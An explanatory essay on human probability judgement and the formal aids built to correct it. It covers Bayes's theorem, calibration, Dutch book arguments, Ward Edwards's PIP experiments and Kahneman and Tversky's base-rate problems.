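# Human probability judgement and the formal systems built to correct it

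## What probability theory requires, what people do, and the argument for formal aids

Probability judgement means assigning a degree of confidence to something uncertain, such as whether a patient has appendicitis or whether it will rain tomorrow. Mathematicians have worked out rules for these degrees of confidence since the seventeenth century. Since the 1960s, psychologists have compared people's judgements with the rules and found that people, including trained experts, often depart from them in the same direction. Over the same decades, other researchers built procedures and computer programs that apply these rules, first in decision analysis, which applies probability theory to practical choices, and later in artificial intelligence. Many of these researchers gave the psychologists' findings as their reason.

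The argument that people reason badly about chance, so a formal system should help them, combines different kinds of claim. A normative theory states how people ought to reason or decide, and a descriptive theory states how they do. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, add the prescriptive question of what would help real people, with their limited attention and mixed feelings, to choose better. They judge a descriptive model by whether it matches observed choices, a normative one by whether it offers an acceptable ideal of rational choice, and a prescriptive one by whether it helps people make better decisions.

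One of their examples shows how far apart the answers can be. McNeil and colleagues asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Treatment A killed 10% of patients at once but left 38% alive after five years, while treatment B killed nobody at once but left only 26% alive after five years. When the figures were given as deaths, 61% preferred B, compared with 37% when the same figures were given as survivors. This descriptive finding shows people breaking a normative rule that few would dispute, that the same information should lead to the same choice. Neither the finding nor the rule settles how a doctor should present the choice. When the experimenters showed both versions together, preferences were close to those for the deaths alone. Most people who saw that they had contradicted themselves wanted to change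 one of their choices, but were not sure which.

### Probability as a degree of belief

Most formal aids treat a probability as one person's degree of belief, given what that person knows, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991), an introduction for AI researchers, contrasts this subjective view with the frequency view, on which a probability is a property of a long series of similar events, such as the share of heads in many coin tosses. Its example is the discovery of a room-temperature superconductor before the year 2000. A subjectivist will give this a probability, but a frequentist will not, because there is no series of similar events to count. With plenty of data the two tend to agree, because the data outweigh whatever opinion the subjectivist began with. But people who build aids mostly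 face events that nobody has counted or could practically count, so they have to ask an expert.

A subjective probability is still not whatever one likes. Bayes's theorem fixes how a belief should change when evidence arrives, and its handiest form uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

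Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". The prior, or base rate, is the probability of the hypothesis before one considers the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose that one machine in ten in a factory has a hidden fault, and that a test gives a warning for 90% of faulty machines and 10% of sound ones. The prior probability of a fault is 1 in 10, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a warning is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 9 to 9, so the posterior probability that a machine with a warning is faulty is one half. Counting machines gives the same result. Among 100 machines, the test gives warnings for 9 of the 10 faulty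 ones and 9 of the 90 sound ones, so half of the 18 warnings are false even though the test is right nine times in ten. Kahneman and Tversky's experiments on base rates, and the dispute over what they show, concern problems of this kind.

Choosing an action depends on what is at stake as well as on what one believes. A utility is a number for how much the decision maker values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Say that stripping down a machine costs 200 and that running a faulty one until it breaks costs 1,000. Before the test, running the machine carries an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so the owner should run it. After a warning, the expected loss is 500, so the owner should pay the 200. This example uses money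 in place of utility, but an owner whom a loss of 1,000 would ruin may count it as far more than five times as bad as a loss of 200, and utilities can also cover pain or years of life. Bell and colleagues cite a theorem that anyone who compares actions consistently, in a precise sense, must behave as if maximising expected utility. They add that real people seldom do, and that people don't have the numbers ready-made in their heads, so an analyst and a client have to construct them bit by bit.

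### Coherence and calibration

A person's probabilities can be judged on both coherence and calibration. They are coherent if they fit together under the rules of probability, which require, for example, that the chance of rain and the chance of no rain add up to 1. They are well calibrated if they match how often the statements turn out to be true. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, explain this with statements to which someone gives a probability of 0.8. If 80% of them turn out true in the long run, the person is well calibrated. If only 70% do, the person is overconfident; if 95% do, underconfident. A single case proves little about calibration, since a dry day does not refute a 70% chance of rain. But if someone gives a probability of 0.7 to 10,000 unrelated statements and only 25 are true, the person is poorly calibrated.

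Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and most other people were overconfident. In one common task, people name a low and a high value for an unknown quantity so that the truth should fall outside the range only 2% of the time. It fell outside 20 to 50% of the time. The forecasters had been stating probabilities daily for years, so practice plausibly explains their skill, but Lichtenstein and colleagues found little research on whether training could bring others to that level.

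Probability judgements can be perfectly coherent and still badly wrong. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) gives the example of someone who assigns a 99% probability to the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% to the claim that it does. These judgements are coherent because they add up to 100%. The South African government of Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief and did not introduce timely treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who assigns 99.9% to the claim that HIV causes AIDS and 1% to the claim that it does not is incoherent, because the total is 100.9%, but is far nearer the truth. An aid that only made people's probabilities add up would correct this harmless error without correcting the false belief that led to those deaths.

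Dawid (1982) points out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated but useless to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. For this reason researchers often use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for none), averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always states 0.3 scores 0.21. A colleague who can identify half of all days as certain to stay dry, and states 0 for those and 0.6 for the rest, scores 0.12. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their scores differ only because the colleague is better at telling dry days from days when it might rain.

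### The betting argument

If coherence guarantees so little, it needs some other defence. The usual one goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, and it uses bets. It treats a degree of belief as the price at which a person thinks a bet fair. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.5 that it will not. This person will pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it does not. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the buyer spends 1.20, gets back 1 and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If the two beliefs added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could buy the tickets from the same person instead, again at a guaranteed profit. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a person a loss in this way a Dutch book.

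The theorem behind this covers every breach of the probability axioms, and in 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse: given some limits on the kinds of bet, nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose betting prices obey the axioms. Vineberg's entry *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains how much this leaves unproved. An incoherent person may never meet a clever bookmaker, and can always decline to bet. Someone who *sold* the two rain tickets for 1.20 would be certain to gain 0.20. And a person who is only fairly confident of a difficult mathematical truth violates the stronger versions of the axioms, which give every logical truth a probability of 1, even though the evidence may warrant only modest confidence. The argument doesn't show that coherent beliefs will be accurate, and it is more convincing as a way of exposing an inconsistency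 than as a forecast of losses. The two tickets together guarantee a payment of 1, yet the buyer has valued them at 1.20.

There is little evidence on whether incoherence leaves people worse off in practice. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature on people whose preferences run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), and who would therefore in theory pay again and again to swap one option for the next. In 107 articles, they found no one who had been continually exploited in this way. They also looked at preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. Of 1,036 articles, four tested whether the reversals cost money, and in those four, people soon learned to avoid the reversals or lose less money from them. In one group, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three rounds of exploitation.

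These results concern preferences among options more than probabilities, and the participants lost money immediately and repeatedly, which helps people learn. A physician whose probabilities do not add up gets no such feedback. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied the beliefs of men deciding whether to have the PSA test for prostate cancer, and found no evidence that beliefs in conflict with Bayes's theorem led to economic loss. But the men's beliefs about the pros and cons of the test did not explain their decisions. Errors in probabilities can hardly do much harm when people do not act on them, so the finding is weak evidence about settings where a treatment depends on the probability.

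### The calculator argument

The builders of formal aids saw the gap between the rules of probability and human practice as an opportunity. Henrion and colleagues argued that the biases and inconsistencies of unaided reasoning are the reason to use normative aids, just as the weakness of mental arithmetic is the reason to use calculators. They were answering some designers of AI programs who had set probability aside for other ways of handling uncertainty and had defended their schemes as closer to the way people think. Henrion and colleagues replied that there was virtually no evidence for this, and that resembling human thought would not be a merit anyway, because the purpose was to improve human reasoning, not to replicate it.

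The quarrel was about expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge and use it to give advice. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, a report on the diagnostic program Pathfinder, describe the traditional kind as mimicking the expert's recommendations. Such a program can help a confused beginner or a tired professional, but it also tends to repeat the expert's mistakes. A normative expert system stores the expert's knowledge as probabilities and preferences and combines them using probability and decision theory. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, makes a similar distinction after reviewing research on expertise, and recommends that system builders model experts where they are strong and consider supporting or replacing them with a normative system where they are weak.

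The comparison with calculators is weakest at the input. A shopper copies the prices from the labels, but the user of a formal aid, or the expert who helped to build it, usually has to supply the probabilities using the same judgement the aid is meant to correct. Henrion and colleagues accept that decision analysis cannot avoid subjective judgement, and they describe its strategy as "divide and conquer". It replaces one hard judgement about the best decision with many simpler ones about the chances of particular events and the value of particular outcomes, then combines them using Bayes's theorem and expected utility. The full case for formal aids rests on five premises.

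1. **Unaided judgement departs from the rules in predictable ways.** If people's errors were random, averaging several opinions would remove much of the trouble without any theory. The difficulty is that psychologists have reported errors in opposite directions. Sometimes people move their beliefs less than Bayes's theorem requires, which is called conservatism, and sometimes they judge as if the prior hardly mattered, which is called base-rate neglect. To call both predictable, one has to be able to tell beforehand which of them a given task will produce.

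2. **The rules are the right standard for the task.** Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, recalls that the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of modern decision theory, limited them to "small worlds", where the decision maker knows every possible state of affairs and every consequence. A card game qualifies. A clinic where the patient may have a disease that nobody has put on the list does not, or not clearly. Henrion and colleagues grant that every model is incomplete, and recommend varying the assumptions to see which of them could change the advice. That is a good check on the assumptions someone has written down, but it cannot reveal the missing disease.

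3. **People judge the parts better than the whole.** Experiments disagree on this. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, a 1996 study of graduate business students, compared direct answers to 32 general-knowledge questions with answers that the researchers computed from the students' conditional probabilities, and the computed answers were more reliable and more accurate. Other researchers have found very little difference between forecasts that people made whole and forecasts assembled from parts. Breaking a problem up may help with some questions and not with others, so a success in one field is weak evidence for the next.

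4. **The assembled answer is more accurate, and not merely more coherent.** A flawless calculation passes on whatever errors it receives. If the true likelihood ratio of the factory warning were 3 and the engineer judged it to be 9, the program would report a probability of one half where the correct figure is one quarter, and its numbers would add up perfectly. Bell and colleagues, who describe themselves as "emotionally and intellectually wedded" to the expected-utility method, admit that they cannot cite a trial in which 50 people learned it, 50 did not, and the first group did better in life. They mention some favourable laboratory results, which they do not expect to convince a sceptic.

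5. **Those who receive the answer use it well.** Several early diagnostic programs performed as well as experts or better, and enthusiasm for them still faded in the early 1970s. Henrion and colleagues suspect that poor interfaces and a bad fit with physicians' habits were part of the reason, and conclude that superior diagnosis alone does not win acceptance. In their view people need to understand why a system recommends one course over another before they will trust it. Even willing users can go wrong. A doctor who takes a program's probability and then adjusts it for a symptom that the program has already taken into account is counting the same evidence twice.

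## Edwards's poker-chip experiments and his division of labour between people and machine

Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, spent much of the 1960s comparing people's judgements with Bayes's theorem under US Air Force contracts. His results bear on two of the premises, that unaided judgement goes wrong in a predictable way and that people judge the parts of a problem better than the whole. The Air Force was interested in command systems. In *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, Edwards (1965) observed that such systems could be very sophisticated at gathering and displaying data, but that the last step was still to show everything to the commander and let him decide, as it had been since Alexander the Great. Any bias in the commander would then become a bias of the whole system.

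In Edwards's first experiment, people judged four hypotheses using twelve kinds of observation, with 48 probabilities on display. They moved their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. The complexity of the task might have explained this, so Edwards and his colleagues looked for the simplest task that still required Bayes's theorem and chose one that used poker chips.

### Two bags of chips

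One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. An experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How probable is it that they came from the mostly red bag?

The coin makes the prior odds 1 to 1. A red chip has a probability of 0.7 if the bag is the mostly red one and 0.3 if it is not, so its likelihood ratio is 7/3. The ratio for a blue chip is 3/7. Since one draw does not affect the next, the ratios multiply:

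posterior odds = 1 × (7/3)^8 × (3/7)^4 = (7/3)^4 ≈ 30

Odds of 30 to 1 equal a probability of about 0.97. Each blue chip cancels a red one, so only the lead of four matters, and 104 red chips against 100 blue would give the same answer. Most people say about 0.7, which would be correct after a single red chip. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013), the online edition of an article from 1968, Edwards offers the rule of thumb that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should.

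Researchers measured the shortfall with an "accuracy ratio", the logarithm of the odds a person states divided by the logarithm of the correct odds. The ratio is 1 for someone who follows Bayes's theorem and less than 1 for someone who is conservative. The person who says 0.7 after a lead of four chips scores 0.25. Scores for 70/30 bags typically ranged from 0.2 to 0.6.

In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) reported three experiments on what affects the size of the shortfall. Neither changing the prior probabilities nor drawing more chips made a difference. Even a lead of 25 chips, which justifies a probability above 0.9999, produced answers of only 0.80 to 0.90. Paying people for accuracy helped them learn and made their answers more alike, but did not eliminate the shortfall. Among the answer formats, people came closest to the theorem when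 they stated odds on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the odds takes up the same space. One payment scheme, which paid in proportion to the probability given to the true bag, brought estimates nearer the theorem on average but also made many of them too high. This is to be expected, because the most profitable answer under that scheme is to claim certainty for whichever bag looks likelier.

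The most awkward finding was that the direction of the error depended on the strength of the evidence. Among 12 people who answered on the logarithmic scale, the average accuracy ratio was 0.32 for bags divided 85/15, 0.52 for 70/30, and 1.42 for 55/45. With the 55/45 bags, where each chip provided little evidence, people revised their estimates more than they should have. Edwards had found the same in an earlier study with nearly worthless data. The error was therefore predictable in these tasks, but anyone who wanted to correct for it would first need to know how informative each observation was.

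There is also some doubt about the standard used to judge the students' estimates. Bayes's theorem requires a smaller change of belief when the source of the evidence may be unreliable, so a student who half suspects that the draws are not random has a reason to change their estimate less. That would explain some caution over strong evidence, but not overreaction to weak evidence.

### Misjudging each chip, or failing to combine them

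Psychologists had two main explanations of conservatism, both described in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969). According to the misperception hypothesis, people misjudge how informative each observation is but combine these wrong values correctly. According to the misaggregation hypothesis, they judge each observation correctly but combine the values incorrectly.

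Both hypotheses can produce the answer 0.7. Suppose a person treats each red chip as 1.24 times as probable from the mostly red bag, when the true figure is 2.33. Multiplying the person's likelihood ratios for four such chips gives odds of 2.33 to 1, or a probability of 0.7. A computer doing the same multiplication would also get 0.7, so it would not help. If the person instead knows that the ratio is 2.33 but cannot multiply four of these mentally, the computer would turn the same knowledge into 0.97. A machine that only combines judgements is therefore useful to the extent that people's errors come from misaggregation.

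The evidence for misperception came largely from asking people how probable various samples were. Their answers differed too little between likely and unlikely samples, and their beliefs about the bags followed from these answers much as Bayes's theorem requires. Edwards objected that the samples contained several chips, so people had to combine evidence before they answered. To test for misaggregation, researchers asked the same people for likelihood ratios and final odds, then multiplied the ratios themselves. In settings from medical diagnosis to simulated military intelligence, the products were closer to the odds given by the theorem than people's final odds were. Du Charme called the agreement among these studies impressive, and Edwards concluded that misaggregation was probably the major cause.

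Du Charme was still not satisfied, because neither hypothesis explained why people were nearly perfect on the first chip of a sequence or why they were more conservative with stronger evidence. He proposed that people dislike stating extreme odds. In his experiments they revised their odds almost perfectly between 1 to 10 and 10 to 1, and revised too little only outside that range. When he set different prior odds, the accurate range moved to centre on them. If he was right, a machine would still help, because the likelihood ratio of a single observation is seldom extreme. But a much simpler method might also help, such as letting people judge the whole case and then using a fixed formula to make their answers more extreme.

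### How PIP worked

Edwards called his remedy a probabilistic information processing system, or PIP. People would judge each item of evidence, and a computer would do the rest. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) describes how a PIP might assess the threat of war.

Before any data arrive, people draw up a list of hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true. Operators then discard irrelevant reports and put the rest into a standard form. Experts estimate how many times more probable each report is if, say, Russia is about to attack than if peace will continue. They must consider only how well the report fits each possibility, not how probable an attack is. With five hypotheses and 100 reports, they supply 400 likelihood ratios. The computer multiplies each ratio by the current odds, and the result becomes the prior odds for the next report. If the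 odds of an attack start at 1 to 5 and three reports have ratios of 2, 1 and 1.5, the new odds are 3 to 5. An experienced officer watches the output and can overrule it if it is absurd. A further program may recommend the action with the highest expected utility.

The experts give ratios instead of separate probabilities because Edwards and five colleagues tried out the task and found that they could not judge the probability of each report under each hypothesis. A report that a diplomatic cake bore candied flowers is more probable than a report that it bore candied edelweiss, whatever Russia intends, because it is less specific. Irrelevant detail of this kind dominated their numbers, but it cancels out in a ratio.

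Multiplying the ratios is only correct if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once one knows which hypothesis is true, one report does not change the probability of another. Edwards gives the example of a murder in which the fatal blow came from behind and to the left. The direction of the blow and a suspect's left-handedness mean little separately but a good deal together, so multiplying two separate judgements would understate the case. Connected reports can also lead people to overstate a case. In *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing* (1971), Edwards describes a photo interpreter who thinks that a blob is a tank, an analyst who reports that the enemy is moving tanks, and a more senior analyst who concludes that an attack is imminent. Each analyst treats the previous person's guess as a fact, and such a chain tends to end in overconfidence.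 PIP did not correct for either problem automatically, so someone had to notice the connection between the reports and adjust the ratios by judgement.

### War and peace in 1975

To test PIP, Edwards and his colleagues invented a world set in 1975, with six powers, among them an expansionist China, a divided Russia and a rich, unarmed Japan. They wrote 50 pages of history to make several wars plausible. Subjects played duty officers in the basement of the Pentagon and considered six hypotheses: four particular wars, "some other major conflict", and peace. Reports came from a missile-warning radar, from spies and diplomats, and from reconnaissance satellites. One report contained an estimate, based on the output of parachute factories and boot shops, that Soviet paratroop units had grown by about 20%. From 777 such items the team assembled 18 scenarios of 60 reports each, and made sure that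 no single report was conclusive.

They recruited 75 male students with good grades, trained them for about ten hours in the history and the sensors, and kept the 36 who did best in a hard two-hour examination. Two later dropped out. The remaining 34 had about six more hours of training, and then each worked in one of four systems. All four systems used the same reports and the same starting odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace over each war.

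- PIP (eight subjects): after each report, the subject gave five likelihood ratios, comparing each war with peace. The computer combined them and did not show him the running total.
- POP (ten subjects): the subject used the same levers and screen, but set them to the current odds of each war against peace, in the light of everything so far.
- PUP (six subjects): the subject wrote down the probability of each war, supposing that this war and peace were the only possibilities.
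- PEP (ten subjects): the subject wrote down a fair price for an insurance policy that would pay 100 if a given war broke out and nothing if peace continued.

PEP stood in for current practice, in which a commander looks at the data and acts, but it did not resemble that practice very closely. A fair price for such a policy is 100 times the probability of war, so people using PEP were making the same judgement as people using PUP, expressed differently.

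The four groups largely agreed about which way the evidence pointed. Across the scenarios, the final odds from PIP had a correlation of at least 0.85 with those from each of the other systems. But the odds from PIP were much more extreme. Edwards fitted a line to each comparison and used it to work out what odds the other groups would give when PIP gave certain odds of war to peace:

| PIP | POP | PUP | PEP |
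|---|---|---|---|
| 99:1 | 4.0:1 | 4.6:1 | 1.9:1 |
| 19:1 | 2.0:1 | 2.4:1 | 1.2:1 |
| 1:1 | 1:1.7 | 1:1.3 | 1:1.9 |
| 1:5 | 1:3.4 | 1:2.4 | 1:2.9 |
| 1:19 | 1:6.0 | 1:4.0 | 1:4.2 |
| 1:99 | 1:11.9 | 1:7.7 | 1:6.6 |

The figures in the top two rows are less certain, because Edwards's plots of the actual scenarios stop at 10 to 1 in favour of war. Figures beyond that point come from extending the lines.

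Edwards measured efficiency by the slopes of these lines on a logarithmic scale, which were 0.422 for POP, 0.388 for PUP and 0.273 for PEP. When the odds from PIP grew tenfold, those from POP grew about 2.6 times and those from PEP less than twice. He calls PIP four times as efficient as current practice in the abstract and five times in the introduction. Dividing 1 by 0.273 gives about 3.7, so "four times" is a fair rounding and "five times" is wrong. His direct comparison of POP with PEP is consistent with this, since its slope of 0.63 multiplied by 0.422 gives 0.27. Even 3.7 is somewhat too high, because scatter in the data flattens a fitted line. Comparing the spread of the final odds in each system avoids this problem, and would put PIP at about three times PEP and twice POP. That is still far more than the 10 or 20% improvement that Edwards had hoped for.

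The scenarios had no correct answers, so Edwards needed another way to judge efficiency. Their writers had particular wars in mind, but he did not accept the writers' intentions as the truth, because only their own opinions connected the reports with the wars. He proposed instead that when several systems agree on a diagnosis, the best is the one that needs the least information to reach it. By this measure, a computer that squared every likelihood ratio before multiplying would double the efficiency of PIP without any more information about the world.

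So the study can show that PIP was less cautious than the others, but not that the others were too cautious. The chip experiments gave reason to think they were, but those results don't transfer easily to this study. About 90% of the ratios in the PIP group were very close to 1, and few exceeded 2, partly because the scenarios turned out much vaguer than the team had intended. People had overreacted to chips from 55/45 bags, which have a ratio of about 1.2, so PIP subjects may also have overstated many small effects, which the computer then multiplied. In scenarios that left POP subjects at their starting odds of 5 to 1 for peace, PIP reached 12 to 1. This difference was unexplained, and Edwards acknowledged that nobody could tell which group was biased. The reports in each scenario were also unrelated by design, which suited PIP because it treats reports separately. Edwards thought that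 PIP would still be ahead with an unfolding story, but perhaps by less.

### Should the experts see the running total?

Edwards suspected that experts who could see the system's current probabilities would choose their estimates to produce the answer they wanted instead of judging the report. Eleven of the original subjects returned for a test of this, which used nine of the more informative scenarios, some of which had been rewritten. All eleven gave likelihood ratios, but six could watch the accumulated probabilities change as they moved the levers and five could not.

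Those who saw the total reached less extreme odds. Their slope was 0.647, roughly halfway between ordinary PIP and POP, as though they were partly setting the display to the values they wanted. Edwards concluded that designers should hide the total, but added that this might be hard to enforce in a real command post. The groups were very small, and one erratic subject produced most of the large ratios in the group that saw the display. Without him, the gap between the groups would have been wider. Again there was no correct answer, so seeing the total may have made people's odds more accurate or less accurate. The better argument for hiding the total is that an expert who adjusts a ratio to suit it is counting the earlier evidence again.

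### A test with correct answers

Lawrence Phillips, Edwards's student and co-author, designed a smaller study that did have correct answers, and Edwards included it in the same report. The subjects were six editors of the university's student newspaper, and the evidence came from their own editorials, in which a computer counted how often each of 30 letter pairs began a word and how often it ended one. The pair "th", for instance, began words about 12 times as often as it ended them.

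Each editor first judged these ratios from experience, then worked through a version of the bag problem. One imaginary bag held all the word beginnings and another held all the endings, and a coin toss had selected one of them. The editor saw ten letter pairs drawn from the selected bag and gave the odds after each. Phillips could then compare the correct odds, the odds the editors stated, and the odds calculated with Bayes's theorem from the editors' own estimated ratios, as in PIP.

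The editors' stated odds were far too conservative. For bags of beginnings they were about a twentieth of the correct odds, and for bags of endings they were out by a factor of more than a thousand. The editors said they had watched for a few telling pairs, such as "th" and "he", and they treated most others as almost worthless. This is good evidence of misaggregation, because the same people had given those other pairs useful ratios when judging them one at a time.

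Their ratios were not very good either. The correlation with the true values was about 0.5 at the first attempt and 0.6 when they repeated the task after the bag problem. Five of the six understated the strength of the evidence and one overstated it. They also leaned towards word beginnings, and this bias became serious when the ratios were multiplied. One editor's first set of judgements implied a ratio of 3.7 for a neutral pair. Ten such pairs in a row would give odds of more than 400,000 to 1, even though they provided no evidence either way. Across the group, the computed odds sometimes exceeded the correct odds, sometimes fell short, and in one set of sequences favoured the wrong bag.

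Phillips then removed each editor's bias from the calculation, and the computed odds fell between the correct odds and the editors' stated odds. Edwards concluded that PIP was far superior to POP and roughly comparable with the ideal. But Phillips had measured the bias by comparing the editors' ratios with the true ratios, and anyone who has the true ratios does not need the editors. Without that correction, the study gives only qualified support to the premise that people judge parts better than wholes. The editors lost much of the evidence's weight when they combined it in their heads. The machine's calculation recovered much of that weight, but it also enlarged errors that the editors' cautious final judgements had kept small.

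Results were also mixed in the two bombing-game studies that Edwards's report covers, in which subjects had to work out the enemy's target. Calculation beat unaided judgement in the simpler game but did slightly worse in the more complicated one, apparently because the subjects had a simpler picture of the game than the experimenters did. Edwards thought that where people can count past cases, as hospitals often can, the counts should replace judgement altogether. Doctors in Leeds later tested such counts against clinicians' own estimates.

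### Why the research faded

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in their review *Behavioral Decision Theory*, found that research on PIP had been abundant up to 1971 but had since dwindled, and that few if any such systems were in operation. They did not attribute this to any one cause. Among the obstacles to decision aids in general, they mentioned managers who hire analysts to remove uncertainty rather than measure it, and users who reject conclusions they cannot explain to others. They also reported a fundamental criticism of PIP, that experts may never have thought about likelihood ratios and may find them harder to judge than the original question.

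Conservatism had come to look like a feature of particular tasks. In problems with several stages, where people reason from a doubtful report to a fact and from the fact to a conclusion, experiments consistently found the opposite error. People settled on the best guess at the first stage and then treated it as fact, much as the analysts did with their tanks. Training did not transfer well to other tasks. In one study, subjects who learned the correct answers in a chip task became accurate at it but lost the benefit when the task changed.

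By the mid-1970s, most psychologists in the field had stopped measuring how far people fell short of Bayes's theorem and had begun to ask what people do instead. Slovic and colleagues credit much of the change to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people are not Bayesians at all, even conservative ones. In their best-known experiments, people neglected the base rate. This finding is compatible with conservatism if people underweight many small pieces of evidence and overweight one striking description.

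## Kahneman and Tversky's base-rate problems and the dispute over what they show

Edwards had found people who moved their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. In the early 1970s Kahneman and Tversky, then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed that when people are asked how probable something is, they often judge instead how closely it resembles a typical case. If so, unaided judgement departs predictably from Bayes's theorem, as the argument for formal aids requires. Critics mostly accepted that people gave the answers reported in the experiments, but disputed whether those answers were errors.

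### Judging by resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky called this mental shortcut the representativeness heuristic. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky give the example of Steve, whose description fits the stereotype of a librarian better than that of a farmer. Even if there are far more farmers than librarians, that doesn't make Steve resemble a farmer, so anyone who judges by resemblance alone will ignore the base rate.

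Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, tested the idea with a sketch of Tom W., a graduate student who was intelligent, orderly, uncreative and given to corny puns. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. A second group of 69 guessed what share of graduate students each field had. A third group, 114 graduate students of psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The third group's ranking correlated at 0.97 with similarity and at -0.65 with the guessed size of the fields. More than 95% of the third group thought Tom more likely to be studying computer science than humanities and education, although the second group had guessed that the latter had about three times as many students.

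Very good evidence could justify such a ranking, but the psychology students did not think the sketch was very good evidence. It came from projective tests, in which people interpret ambiguous pictures, and the students expected predictions from such tests to be right only 23% of the time. In a preprint of the paper, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) report that they then told the students Tom was in fact training to teach handicapped children, and asked them to explain his choice. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be wrong.

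In the best-known experiment, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rate explicitly. They told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and that the five descriptions on the form had been drawn at random from this set. They told another 86 people that the set contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One description was of Jack, a 45-year-old father of four who had no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Participants then estimated the probability that each man was an engineer or, on half of the forms, a lawyer.

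Nobody knows exactly how strongly a love of carpentry points to engineering, but the experiment did not depend on it. The likelihood ratio of a description is the same for both groups, so their posterior odds should differ only by the ratio of their prior odds:

(70/30) ÷ (30/70) ≈ 5.4

If the group with few engineers gives a man a 50% chance of being one, the other group should give him about 84%. The actual averages over the five descriptions were 50% and 55%. When people had no description, they used the base rates correctly and answered 30% and 70%. But they ignored the base rates for a man called Dick, whose description deliberately contained no clue to his profession, and the median answer in both groups was 50%.

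Benjamin's *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* (2019) reports that other researchers have reproduced the result for Jack many times, although their participants often gave the base rate some weight. The result for Dick is much less reliable, since in several experiments people used the base rate, as they should. Benjamin also describes an experiment by Troutman and Shanteau (1977), which suggests that the act of revising a belief is enough to weaken the prior. After a draw of beads that favoured one of two boxes, people gave that box an average probability of 69.9%. The experimenters then drew a sample containing no beads and asked for a new estimate, and the average fell to 66.9%.

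### Cabs and disease tests

Kahneman and Tversky's cab problem consists mostly of percentages, with no character sketch to compare with a stereotype. In a city, 85% of the cabs belong to the Blue company and 15% to the Green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness identifies it as Green. A court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that he names each colour correctly about 80% of the time. What is the chance that the cab was Green?

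P(Green | witness names Green) = (0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

So the cab was probably Blue and the witness was probably wrong, even though he is right 80% of the time overall. His accuracy depends on which colour he names. Out of 100 typical cabs, he would call 71 Blue, 68 of them correctly, and 29 Green, only 12 of them correctly.

Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high-school graduates in a study published in 1980. Benjamin reports that about 10% answered close to 41%, while 36% gave the most common answer, 80%. Other researchers found the same pattern when 99% of the cabs were Blue, which makes the correct answer about 4%.

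Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School a shorter question. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease, if you know nothing about their symptoms? If the test detects every case, the answer is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999), or about 2%. Of the 60, 11 gave this answer and 27 said 95%.

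Ayton and Pascoe (1995), in *Bias in human judgement under uncertainty?*, describe a similar problem that David Eddy gave to physicians. An examination has put the chance that a patient's breast lesion is cancerous at 1%. The patient then has an X-ray, which comes back positive. Such X-rays are positive for 79.2% of malignant lesions and 9.6% of benign ones. The chance of cancer is now just under 8%, but most of the physicians said about 75%.

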